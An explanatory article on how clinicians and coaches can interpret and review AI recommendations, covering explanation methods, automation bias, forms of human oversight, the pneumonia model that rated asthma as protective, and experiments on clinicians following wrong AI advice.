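# Interpretability and human review of AI recommendations in medicine and sport

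## What clinicians and coaches need to know about an AI recommendation

Hospitals and sports clubs use AI systems that turn data about a person into advice about that person. In medicine, this software is a type of clinical decision support (CDS), which gives health professionals patient-specific information or recommendations, from drug-interaction alerts to estimates of the risk of sepsis, the body's life-threatening response to infection. In team sport, similar systems use running distances, sleep reports and past injuries to estimate who is likely to get hurt. A person is usually still responsible for the final decision. Interpretability concerns whether that person can see how the system reached its output. Human review means that someone examines the output and has the authority, time and information to overrule it. Most of the research on both, and nearly all of the rules, come from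 medicine. Sport has a growing number of prediction models, but few studies have tested whether people make better decisions with them, and there are hardly any rules about who must check them.

### Two invented recommendations

A junior doctor on a surgical ward gets an alert that a patient is at high risk of sepsis, with a recommendation to start a broad-spectrum antibiotic within the hour. The patient is a 68-year-old man two days out from a bowel operation, with a temperature of 38.1 °C, a heart rate of 104 and a penicillin allergy in his notes. To disagree, the doctor would need to know which readings set off the alert and when the nurses took them. A fast pulse and a mild fever are common after surgery without any infection, so the doctor would need to know whether the system's inputs included the operation. The doctor would also want to know whether the choice of drug accounted for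 the patient's allergy and kidney function, which guideline or trial supports treating at this level of risk, and how often the alert is right for surgical patients in this hospital.

When a football club's dashboard flags a midfielder as having a high injury risk and recommends resting him on Saturday, the coach needs to know the figure behind the flag, what it is being compared with, the period it covers, and how the developers define an injury. A torn hamstring and a bruise that keeps a player out of one training session may both count. If the midfielder spent last week with his national team and wore a different tracking device, the score may reflect a gap in the data. The coach also needs some evidence that resting flagged players lowers their risk, since rest might only postpone it to the following week.

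The doctor can find out more afterwards about whether the AI was right than the coach can. Blood cultures usually come back within a few days and give a partial check on the alert. If the midfielder sits out and stays healthy, nobody learns whether he would have got hurt.

The basis of a recommendation is the inputs, sources, logic and validation evidence that a reviewer needs to judge the advice. "Basis" is also a legal term in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks whether a clinician can independently review the basis of a recommendation.

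### Four things that people call an explanation

A vendor can supply any one of four quite different things and truthfully claim to have explained the system.

A general explanation of a model describes which inputs it uses and how they move the output across everyone it scores. A hospital or club needs this when choosing between products. Researchers in team sport mostly provide this kind of explanation. *Injury Prediction and Risk Modelling in Team Sports Using Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the published models, found that studies which addressed explanation at all mostly ranked the influential variables, with running load and previous injury near the top. Such a ranking can show a coach that sprinting influences the model's output, but it doesn't explain why the model flagged a particular midfielder on a particular day.

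For that, the coach needs the reason for the individual output. One common method, SHAP (Shapley Additive exPlanations), uses game theory to assign each input a value for how much it influenced the result in one case. *A Narrative Review for a Machine Learning Application in Sports* describes its use on a neural network that forecasts football injuries. *Stop comparing spells*, an essay on reasoning in quantitative medicine, shows why such reasons matter with a case similar to the surgical patient's, in which a sepsis score flags someone who looks stable. Whether to act depends on whether the model detected an early decline in the vital signs or relied on a chance pattern in its training data. But even a correct explanation of an output can fail to justify treatment. A heart rate of 104 may be exactly why the alert fired, yet be poor grounds for giving an antibiotic two days after an operation.

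Clinicians and coaches can use the evidence behind the advice, such as guidelines, trials and cohort studies, to judge whether the recommended action is sound medicine or sound training. That evidence doesn't show whether the system used it, or whether this patient resembles the people in the trials. The gap is larger in sport, because being able to predict an injury doesn't mean being able to prevent it. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in sports medicine*, a review of the field, calls for prospective studies that test whether acting on AI advice reduces injuries or improves recovery.

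Finally, clinicians and coaches need to know how accurate the system has been for people like the one they are treating or coaching. For example, a sepsis alert might catch 80% of true cases and wrongly flag 10% of patients without sepsis (the numbers are invented). On a ward where 5 in 100 patients have sepsis, it would flag 4 of them and an average of 9.5 of the other 95, so only about 30% of its alerts would be right. On a unit where 20 in 100 have sepsis, two thirds of its alerts would be right. The error rates can also differ between groups of patients, and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, warns that average accuracy can hide systematic failure in some groups.

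Such records are expensive to build. In the Harvard Gazette interview *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?*, Harvard law professor I. Glenn Cohen said people at large hospital systems had told him that vetting one complex algorithm and its local use can cost $300,000 to $500,000. He also said that results may differ greatly between hospitals with different staff, training and resources. A football squad of 25 provides little data to learn from, since it has few injuries in a season. Even with an excellent record, a doctor cannot use it to determine whether a particular alert is wrong.

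### Interpretable models, post-hoc explanations and traceability

An interpretable model is one whose own structure lets a person see how each input changes the output. Logistic regression, a standard tool of medical statistics, is the usual example. It computes the odds of an event from

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

where p is the probability of the event, each x is an input and each β is a weight. Raising e to the power of a weight gives that input's odds ratio. A weight of 0.69 on "previous hamstring injury" would mean that such an injury roughly doubles the odds, the other inputs being equal. In many neural networks no such reading exists. *Role of artificial intelligence in ICU therapeutic decision-making for severe infections* describes the usual remedy, a more readable model that tries to reproduce the predictions of the opaque one. That is a post-hoc explanation: an account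 of an output that a separate method produces after the fact, and which may not match how the model computed it.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case against relying on these explanations in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argued that if an explanation matched the original model completely, one could discard the model and keep the explanation. So the explanation must depart from the model somewhere, and the user cannot see where. Even an explanation that reproduces the model's outputs may
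 name the wrong inputs, because two models can reach the same answers from different inputs. For example, it might attribute the midfielder's score to his sprint distance when the model used his minutes on the pitch, because the two rise together. Rudin's argument is strongest against explanation models that imitate a whole black box. An attribution for one patient is a narrower claim and may well be accurate for that patient, but the doctor has no way to check.

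Researchers disagree about whether choosing a readable model means giving up accuracy. According to the football review, neural networks are generally more accurate. For data made up of well-chosen, meaningful variables, Rudin calls the trade-off a myth and writes that the difference in accuracy is often insignificant. Training-load and injury records are roughly that kind of data, so a club has good reason to ask how a readable model compares before it buys an opaque one.

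Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation or reasoning text reflects what produced the output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language software, distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The paper suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. The reader of such an explanation is convinced by it and stops checking.

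Traceability lets a later reader reconstruct which data, model version, sources and human actions led to a decision. *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, 2023), a guideline on healthcare AI agreed by 117 experts from 50 countries, lists traceability and explainability as separate principles. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians, says that people often confuse the two. An investigator can learn from a complete log, months later, that the system never received the allergy record. The log helps the doctor who is prescribing only if someone has put the relevant part on the screen.

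### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss what the system did not flag. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic because an alert fired, when the fever has another cause, makes an error of commission. It is an error of omission when a player limps through the warm-up and the coach keeps him on the team sheet because the dashboard shows him in green. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested medical students for both kinds of error in a simulated prescribing system. The students missed a prescribing error in 78% of scenarios where the system failed to flag it, compared with 49% when they had no decision support.

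Omission errors are harder for explanations to address, because explanations accompany outputs and there is nothing to explain when an alert doesn't fire. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical decision support (CDS), treats this problem separately, as a tendency to take a missing alert or a low-risk score as active reassurance. The aim of review is appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so a reviewer who distrusts all advice also fails.

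### Forms of human review

Human review can take four forms, which place different demands on the reviewer. The reviewer may have to approve each recommendation before anyone acts on it, be able to override a system that otherwise runs on its own, check a sample of decisions afterwards, or receive only the cases that the system or a colleague flags as uncertain.

| Form of review | Time | Competence | Information | Authority |
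|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Minutes for every case, with a cap on cases per shift | Ability to reach a decision without the system | The output, its reasons, and facts the system lacked | Power to refuse |
| Right to override | Enough warning to act before harm occurs | Knowledge of how the system fails | A signal that separates a bad output from an unusual one | Written permission to override and to halt the system |
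| Review of samples | Hours free of live cases | Skill in audit as well as in the field | Logs, overrides and later outcomes, including cases with no alert | Power to have the system changed or withdrawn |
| Escalation | A second reviewer within reach | More expertise than the first reviewer | The reason for the referral and the degree of uncertainty | The final say in a disagreement |

Requiring a person's approval before acting on a recommendation is the strictest form of human review and the slowest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that it turns into rubber-stamping when there are many cases. To counter this, the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) proposes capping the workload for each shift, giving reviewers no other duties during review, and periodically testing how they decide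 without the system. The Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions and its advice concerns automated decisions in general, so a hospital would have to adapt it.

Clinicians and coaches can have a formal right to override an AI recommendation but little practical ability to do so. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a profiling algorithm that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people. Client advisers had the authority to change its classifications, but they had heavy caseloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. A junior doctor whose consultant expects staff to follow the sepsis alert is in much the same position.

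Reviewing a sample of decisions afterwards takes less work per decision but comes too late to help the patients in the sample. It is useful mainly for finding patterns. The EDPS checklist gives 10% of decisions as an example sampling rate and calls for the sample to include different outcomes. For the sepsis alert, this would mean reviewing the charts of patients the system did not flag, because the cases it missed produced no alerts.

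Escalating only the hard cases may be an efficient way to use human attention, but it depends on the system identifying those cases. EDPS cautions that systems often cannot judge the limits of their abilities, and a system that gives an unusual patient a confident score will not escalate the case. Even a system that detects high uncertainty may continue unless its designers built in a way to hand the case to a person. Clinicians also need their own way to refer cases for further review, and someone must make the final decision when two reviewers disagree.

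None of these forms makes up for a bad product. The Global Privacy Assembly (2025), an international forum of data-protection authorities, resolved that human oversight is not an adequate remedy for a fundamentally flawed system. *Beyond Automation*, a paper on medical responsibility, adds that reviewers also need independence, because a clinician who can't risk contradicting the system does not supervise it.

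### How a clinician differs from a coach

A physician practises under a licence that a medical regulator can suspend or withdraw. The American Medical Association's *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor* distinguishes AI as a supporting tool from the practice of medicine. A coach may hold a federation's certificate, which covers training athletes but gives no authority to diagnose or treat them. The coach can rest a player for any reason, including a red mark on a dashboard, but cannot declare an injured hamstring healed because the mark is green.

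Their legal duties of care differ accordingly, and the details vary by country. A doctor must generally meet the standard of a competent member of the profession, and must also obtain consent and keep confidences. A coach must take reasonable care not to expose athletes to undue danger, which does not assume medical judgement. Confidentiality can also leave the coach with less information than the club doctor, who has the medical record behind the colour.

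A reviewer's interests can also bias the review. Club owners judge coaches by results, so a coach who wants the midfielder to play on Saturday has a motive to dismiss the warning, while one who has lost patience with the player has a motive to believe it. Doctors have conflicts of interest too, over fees, beds and targets, and a club doctor works for the organisation that wants the player on the pitch. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists "fitting intentions" as a condition of effective review, alongside information and the power to intervene. The EDPS cites an experiment by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness when they reviewed AI recommendations. The participants were neither doctors nor coaches, so the result is only suggestive for a club,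 but people in clubs face the same kind of pressure, and coaches face it unusually directly.

### Physicians' use of AI in 2026

The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covers U.S. physicians' use of AI, which the association calls "augmented intelligence". Of the 1,342 physicians who answered the question on use in January and February 2026, 72% had at least one AI application in their practice, 9% were unsure which ones their practice offered, and 19% reported none. The association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), reports that 81% use AI, but this figure includes those who were unsure. It compares the 81% with 38% in 2023, when the questionnaire had no option for being unsure. Counting only physicians who named a use, the share rose from 38% to 72%. That comparison is also inexact, because the 2026 survey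 listed more applications and included partly completed questionnaires.

Most of this use is quite different from the sepsis alert. Respondents most often used AI to summarize research and standards of care (39%, up from 13% in 2024), and 30% used it to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. Only 17% used it to assist with diagnosis. The survey has no separate figures for team doctors and did not cover coaches.

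What physicians want matches the lists above fairly closely. About 88% rated it important that a trusted body validate a tool's safety and efficacy and monitor it over time, and they ranked clear liability rules highest among possible regulatory steps. Physicians are weaker on competence, as 27% had received no AI training from any source, and only 11% of those with some training described it as a lot.

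## The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

In the 1990s a Pittsburgh research team built models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, and at least one of them predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma than for other patients. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The case has become a popular example in the debate over whether people must be able to understand a medical model before they use it.

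### The project and its data

The goal of the Cost-Effective Health-Care project was to find patients with pneumonia whom doctors could safely treat at home, which is cheaper than a hospital stay and usually more comfortable. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) described the ideal model as one that needed only a few findings and that a physician could work out on paper.

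*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of them died. Each record held 46 inputs, including age, breathing rate, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers built eight models from 9,847 of the records and tested them on the other 4,352. Among patients predicted to survive, the death rates for all eight models were within one percentage point of each other. The researchers estimated that a future study would need at least 27,000 cases to distinguish logistic regression from any of the other models.

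One of the eight was a set of if-then rules. A typical rule put patients under 23 with a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5 in the low-risk group. Ambrosino and colleagues could make the rules more cautious by raising the penalty for classifying a patient who then died as low-risk. When they set that penalty at 30 times the one for the opposite error, the rules classified 1,521 test patients as low-risk, and 15 of those died. That death rate met the project clinicians' target of about 1%.

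All of these patients had been in hospital, so the models could learn only who died after hospital treatment. To use the models for deciding who could stay at home, Cooper and colleagues had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They stated this assumption and explained that ideal data would probably never exist, because a trial that sent severely ill patients home at random would be unethical. However, a related study had already collected records of patients treated in hospital and at home, and the team planned to build models from those next.

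### Why asthma looked protective

The 1995 and 1997 papers list asthma as an input but don't report a rule about it. The story comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), whose first author, Rich Caruana, had also worked on the 1997 study. The 2015 paper reports that the rule-learning program, run on one of the pneumonia datasets, produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana and his colleagues' explanation is that hospitals usually sent patients with both asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the treatment that had lowered these patients' risk.

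This explanation is plausible, but Caruana and colleagues don't report how many patients with asthma went to intensive care. Other causes may have contributed. They suspect that people with chronic lung disease get care earlier, which could also be true of people with asthma. The database also recorded a condition as absent if it was missing from the notes, so the asthma input partly depends on whether someone wrote down the patient's history. None of these causes would justify sending a patient home because of asthma.

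The team had considered a neural network for a clinical trial because it was the most accurate model. Nobody had found the asthma pattern inside the network, but the researchers inferred that it must be there because the much simpler rules had picked it up. They knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining the network without the asthma patients, but they worried that the network might contain similar patterns they didn't know about. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical example. If pregnant women with pneumonia also receive aggressive treatment, a network could learn to rate pregnancy as protective and recommend against admitting them.

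The team therefore went ahead with logistic regression. It had also given asthma a negative weight, but the researchers could see the weight and change it by hand. The network was never used on patients. According to *Interpretable machine learning* (2019), a hospital that used the model without inspecting it would have given patients with asthma lower priority for admission.

### How a generalised additive model works

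Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 records in 2015 with a type of model that is more flexible than logistic regression but still readable. A generalised additive model predicts the log-odds of death as a constant plus one curve for each input. The version they used also includes a few terms for pairs of inputs:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

The pneumonia model gives each input its own function f, which can take almost any shape, whereas logistic regression adds the same amount to the log-odds for every extra year of age. The model's age curve is flat from 18 to 50, rises slowly until 66 and then climbs steeply until about 90. The graph of this curve shows what any age contributes. The pair terms capture cases where the effect of one input depends on another. For example, cancer raised the risk most in the youngest patients. A reader can view each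 pair term as a heat map.

The program fits the single-input curves first. It then ranks the possible pairs of inputs by how much each would reduce the remaining error, and keeps the best few. For the pneumonia model, it kept 10 of 1,035 possible pairs. Together with the 46 single-input curves, these made 56 terms. Each term averages zero across the training patients, so the constant alone gives roughly the average risk, and removing a term does not raise or lower predictions overall.

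In this invented example, a 34-year-old woman has asthma and pneumonia, and all the terms missing from this table are zero for her. Raising e to the power of each contribution gives the factor by which it multiplies her odds of dying.

| Term | Contribution to log-odds | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −2.20 | (starting odds 0.111) |
| Age 34 | −0.25 | 0.78 |
| Asthma | −0.30 | 0.74 |
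| Normal blood urea | −0.20 | 0.82 |
| Breathing rate 24 | −0.15 | 0.86 |
| Age and breathing rate together | +0.05 | 1.05 |
| Total | −3.05 | (final odds 0.047) |

Odds of 0.047 correspond to a 4.5% predicted risk of death. If the hospital treats patients at home when their risk is below 5%, the model recommends sending her home. A clinician who sorts the terms by size will find asthma at the top of those that lower her predicted risk, and can confirm from the asthma graph that the model does this for everyone with asthma. Setting the term to zero raises her predicted risk to 6.0%, which is enough to admit her, and setting it to +0.30 raises it to 7.9%. The hospital records can't show which of these values is right because they contain no patients with asthma who stayed at home.

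Deleting asthma from the data and retraining the model is a less reliable fix. The records also include wheezing and chronic lung disease, and a retrained model could use those to recover some of the same pattern. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a correlated input changes the remaining curves. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) instead suggests adding a missing input that is closely correlated with asthma. The retrained model would then probably show that asthma by itself raises the risk. A record of how intensively the hospital treated each patient might serve, but a doctor deciding on admission would have to assume a level of care, since the treatment hasn't happened yet.

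### What readability cost in accuracy

Researchers often compare such models by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Caruana and colleagues write that the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, which makes giving up the network seem like a large loss of accuracy. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports the same figures for a separate group of 2,287 patients, some of whom doctors had treated at home. The models in that study predicted "dire outcomes", which meant death, severe complications or certain admissions to intensive care.

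| Model | AUC for death (14,199 patients) | AUC for dire outcomes (2,287 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.774 |
| If-then rules | not in the comparison | 0.851 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | not in the comparison |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | not in the comparison |
| Additive model, single inputs only | 0.854 | not in the comparison |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | not in the comparison |
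| Best neural network | not in the comparison | 0.863 |

On the smaller group, the if-then rules did almost as well as the network, and the difference was not statistically significant. Logistic regression may have done badly for a technical reason. Its score fell from 0.828 with 1,200 training patients to 0.774 with 1,601, and Cooper and colleagues suspected its method of selecting inputs. On the larger group, the additive model with pairs beat every model in the table. Caruana and colleagues put the old network about 0.02 above logistic regression on those records, which would make it roughly equal to their additive model, but they didn't include it in their comparison. So for pneumonia, there is only weak evidence that a readable model is much less accurate.

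### What a reader still has to know

The asthma term accurately described what had happened to patients with asthma under the care hospitals gave them. Testing the model on the 4,352 held-out patients could not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same care. Correcting the term would probably have made the test score slightly worse. A person had to know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and then work out why the data showed the opposite.

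The 2015 model also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, probably for similar reasons. The team in the 1990s had missed both patterns, although it had readable models too. Other curves in the new model reflected how staff had recorded the data. Patients without a blood urea result had a lower risk, presumably because doctors didn't order the test for people who looked well. The heart-rate curve had no data between 40 and 120 beats a minute, because the database coded every value in that range as normal. For some features, Caruana and colleagues could only suggest explanations. A jump in risk at age 86 might mean that doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it might be an artefact of the model.

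An apparent protective effect can also come from a model that is too simple. *Learning to model pediatric asthma exacerbation from multiple risk factors* (2026) examined asthma attacks among children in coastal Virginia. In a standard regression, the air pollutant sulphur dioxide seemed to protect them. The effect disappeared in models that allowed pollutants to interact with each other and with temperature. These models were easier to explain than a neural network but less accurate. Interaction terms did not fix the pneumonia model, because asthma's apparent protective effect there likely came from a treatment decision that the model's inputs didn't include.

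The same pattern could easily appear in a sports club's records. If a club gives lighter training to players who have had hamstring injuries, and the lighter training works, its records may make it look as if an old hamstring injury lowers the risk of a new one. A coach who believed that would put those players back on full training.

### Readable models or proven ones

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read from the start. The pneumonia data suit her argument well because the inputs were few and meaningful, and the readable models were about as accurate as the others. Her position is harder to apply to the other model in the 2015 paper, which uses 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms to predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Caruana and colleagues illustrated it by showing the six most important terms for each of three patients.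 Sorting the terms by importance helps a doctor who is looking at one patient, but there are too many graphs for anyone to check them all for another misleading pattern like the one for asthma.

In a talk on machine learning in healthcare, Caruana (2017) nevertheless said that a hypothetical model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on a million patients, would be unsafe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it.

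Defenders of opaque models point out that medicine already uses treatments no one fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. Defenders conclude that careful testing deserves more trust than a good explanation, and that choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to interpret can lead to deaths.

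In the 2005 study, Cooper and colleagues estimated that the best neural network would have admitted 43% of the test patients, while doctors had admitted 59%. They put the possible saving across American emergency departments at about $1.5 billion a year in 1994 dollars. The network would have sent 394 patients home, of whom only five had a dire outcome. But 132 of those 394 had been treated in hospital, so the estimate assumes that they would have done equally well at home. The asthma case is a reason to doubt that assumption. The evidence for the network's recommendations to admit patients is firmer, because doctors had treated at home 18 patients whom it would have admitted, and three of them had dire outcomes.

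A defender of opaque models can rightly reply that the network in the asthma story made no error, because it predicted deaths under normal hospital care. The mistake would have been to use it to predict what would happen to a patient who went home. But the network had never passed the kind of test that justifies aspirin, a trial that measures what happens to people who take the drug. The equivalent for a model is to give its advice to some doctors and not to others, and compare their patients' outcomes. Cooper and colleagues proposed such a trial in 1997. Their 2005 paper cites a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving clinicians the output of a mortality model reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients.

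Even a good trial could miss the asthma problem. Suppose a trial has 5,000 patients in each group, 5% of them have asthma, and the model's advice doubles the risk of death for patients with asthma from 2% to 4% (the numbers are invented). About five patients with asthma would die in the group treated without the model and ten in the group treated with it, a difference that could easily arise by chance. If the advice helped everyone else a little, the trial would count as a success. Researchers who had read the model beforehand would know to enrol more patients with asthma and count their deaths separately, so a readable model is useful even to people who would rather rely on trials.

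Post-hoc explanations would let a hospital keep the opaque model, but Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) doubted that they help with decisions about individual patients. Boris Babic of the University of Toronto and I. Glenn Cohen also criticised them, in a paper covered by HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, because the decision still comes from the opaque function. In the pneumonia case, this would have mattered most when the team tried to repair the model, because a clinician can change the asthma term in an additive model, whereas changing an explanation doesn't change the network.

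*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, published in the Hastings Center Report, replies to critics of this kind that even an approximate explanation can improve users' working knowledge of the system, make clinicians and AI more accurate together, and help clinicians justify their decisions. The first benefit applies here. If the team had been able to run an attribution method such as SHAP on many patients, it would probably have seen asthma lowering the network's risk scores instead of having to infer this from the rules. Experiments are needed to determine whether explanations make clinicians more accurate. As a justification, though, the explanation could have done harm in this case. A doctor who read that the woman's risk was low because of her asthma would have had an accurate account of the model's output but a bad reason to send her home.

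## Experiments on whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice

In a study published in JAMA in December 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that an AI system is wrong. They trained models to be biased, showed some clinicians which parts of an X-ray had influenced each model, and measured how often clinicians reached the right diagnosis. The biased models made clinicians much less accurate, and the explanations did little to prevent this.

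### A test with deliberately biased models

Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states took part in an online survey. Each reviewed the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden and severe breathing problem. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease) was a cause.

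The clinician reviewed the first two cases without AI. In the next six, the clinician also saw a model's score for each disease. The scores came from a standard model in three cases and a biased model in the other three. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Real models can pick up misleading patterns by accident, as the pneumonia models did with asthma.

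The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see a heat map on the X-ray along with the scores. The other 231 saw only the scores.

| What the clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from baseline in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | baseline (68.3% to 77.8%) |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
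| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heat maps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost to the biased models (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have had no effect, or they may have undone more than half of the harm, so the experiment is stronger evidence against a full recovery than against a partial one. The evidence that heat maps helped with the standard model is also weak, because the gains with and without them differ by only 1.5 points and their confidence intervals overlap.

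Most of the lost accuracy was in specificity, according to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors. In other words, the biased models mainly led clinicians to diagnose diseases that the patients didn't have.

### How a heat map is made

A neural network for X-rays passes the image through many layers of filters. Each filter responds to a particular pattern and produces a grid of numbers, which record how strongly it responded at each place in the image. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers to more complex shapes.

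One widely used method for making heat maps, Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), starts from the grids in the last of these layers. For each grid, it calculates how much the pneumonia score would change if the numbers in that grid rose slightly, and averages the result to get a weight. It then adds up the weighted grids at each position and replaces any negative total with zero:

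heat(i, j) = max(0, w₁A₁(i, j) + w₂A₂(i, j) + …)

Here A₁(i, j) is the response of the first filter at position (i, j), and w₁ is its weight. Software enlarges the resulting grid, colours it and lays it over the X-ray.

A heat map adds together the weighted responses of a model's filters, so it can show which parts of an image affected the model's output but not which features the model detected there. Suppose one filter responds to cloudy lung tissue and another to thin bone, and both have a weight of 0.5. A response of 3 from either filter produces a heat of 1.5 at that spot, which appears as the same shade of red. A doctor would accept cloudy lung tissue, but not thin bone, as a reason to suspect pneumonia, and the map doesn't show which one the model detected.

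Heat maps are also coarse. A common type of network reduces an X-ray to a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell covers a square of an adult's chest roughly five centimetres wide, which may contain rib, lung and part of the heart. The colours can also mislead, because software often scales them to the highest value in each image, so a pneumonia score of 10 out of 100 can produce as bright a patch as a score of 90.

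### Why the heat maps did not protect clinicians

Jabbour and her colleagues tried to design the biased models' heat maps so that clinicians could easily spot the bias. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that these maps highlighted only areas unrelated to the disease. For patients over 80, for example, the map could highlight areas of low bone density. The researchers expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the score.

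To use the explanation to reject a wrong score, a clinician had to know what the colours meant, recognise that the highlighted area had no bearing on pneumonia, and conclude that the score was worthless for that patient. They then had to judge the case without being influenced by the score they had already seen. Jabbour attributed the problem to the first steps, saying that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. The participants were clinicians who treat patients, and others with more training in reading images might have understood the maps better.

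AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, so many had little reason to be suspicious. That figure measures general awareness, not the share who missed the bias during the task. For the task, Miliard's *JAMA research* quotes the researchers' conclusion that the explanations "did not help clinicians recognize systematically biased AI models."

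It is hard to tell whether clinicians would do better or worse on a ward. An editorial published with the study warned that time pressure would probably make such errors more common, but clinicians may be more careful with a real patient than with an online survey.

Heat maps may be more useful to people who inspect a model before a hospital adopts it. According to *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, researchers have used them to examine models that detect COVID-19 on chest scans. An inspector can look at hundreds of maps and notice that they repeatedly highlight the bones, whereas a clinician sees one map while treating a patient.

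### Wrong advice from a colleague or a computer

People also follow wrong advice when they think it comes from another person. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI system and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

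Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they believed it came from AI, but they were just as likely to follow it. The supposed source made no significant difference to accuracy for either the radiologists or the other physicians. But radiologists performed about 40% better with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. A hospital may therefore learn little about whether its doctors follow an AI system by asking whether they trust it.

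In calculating accuracy, Gaube and colleagues counted any disagreement with wrong advice as a correct diagnosis, even if the physician's alternative was also wrong. A physician who agreed with everything would have scored 100% on right advice and 0% on wrong advice. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it can't show how many physicians would have made the same mistakes unaided.

Gaube and colleagues also conclude that some physicians are consistently susceptible to wrong advice. Among the radiologists, 28% accepted both wrong diagnoses and 28% rejected both, compared with 42% and 17% of the other physicians. But if every radiologist had an even chance of catching each error, about 25% would accept both and 25% would reject both. The radiologists' results are close to that, so two cases per person are too few to tell whether the radiologists who accepted both errors are consistently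 susceptible or missed both by chance.

### How much experience protects

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), tested whether experience helps radiologists reject wrong advice. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The interface could also display a heat map, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

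| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

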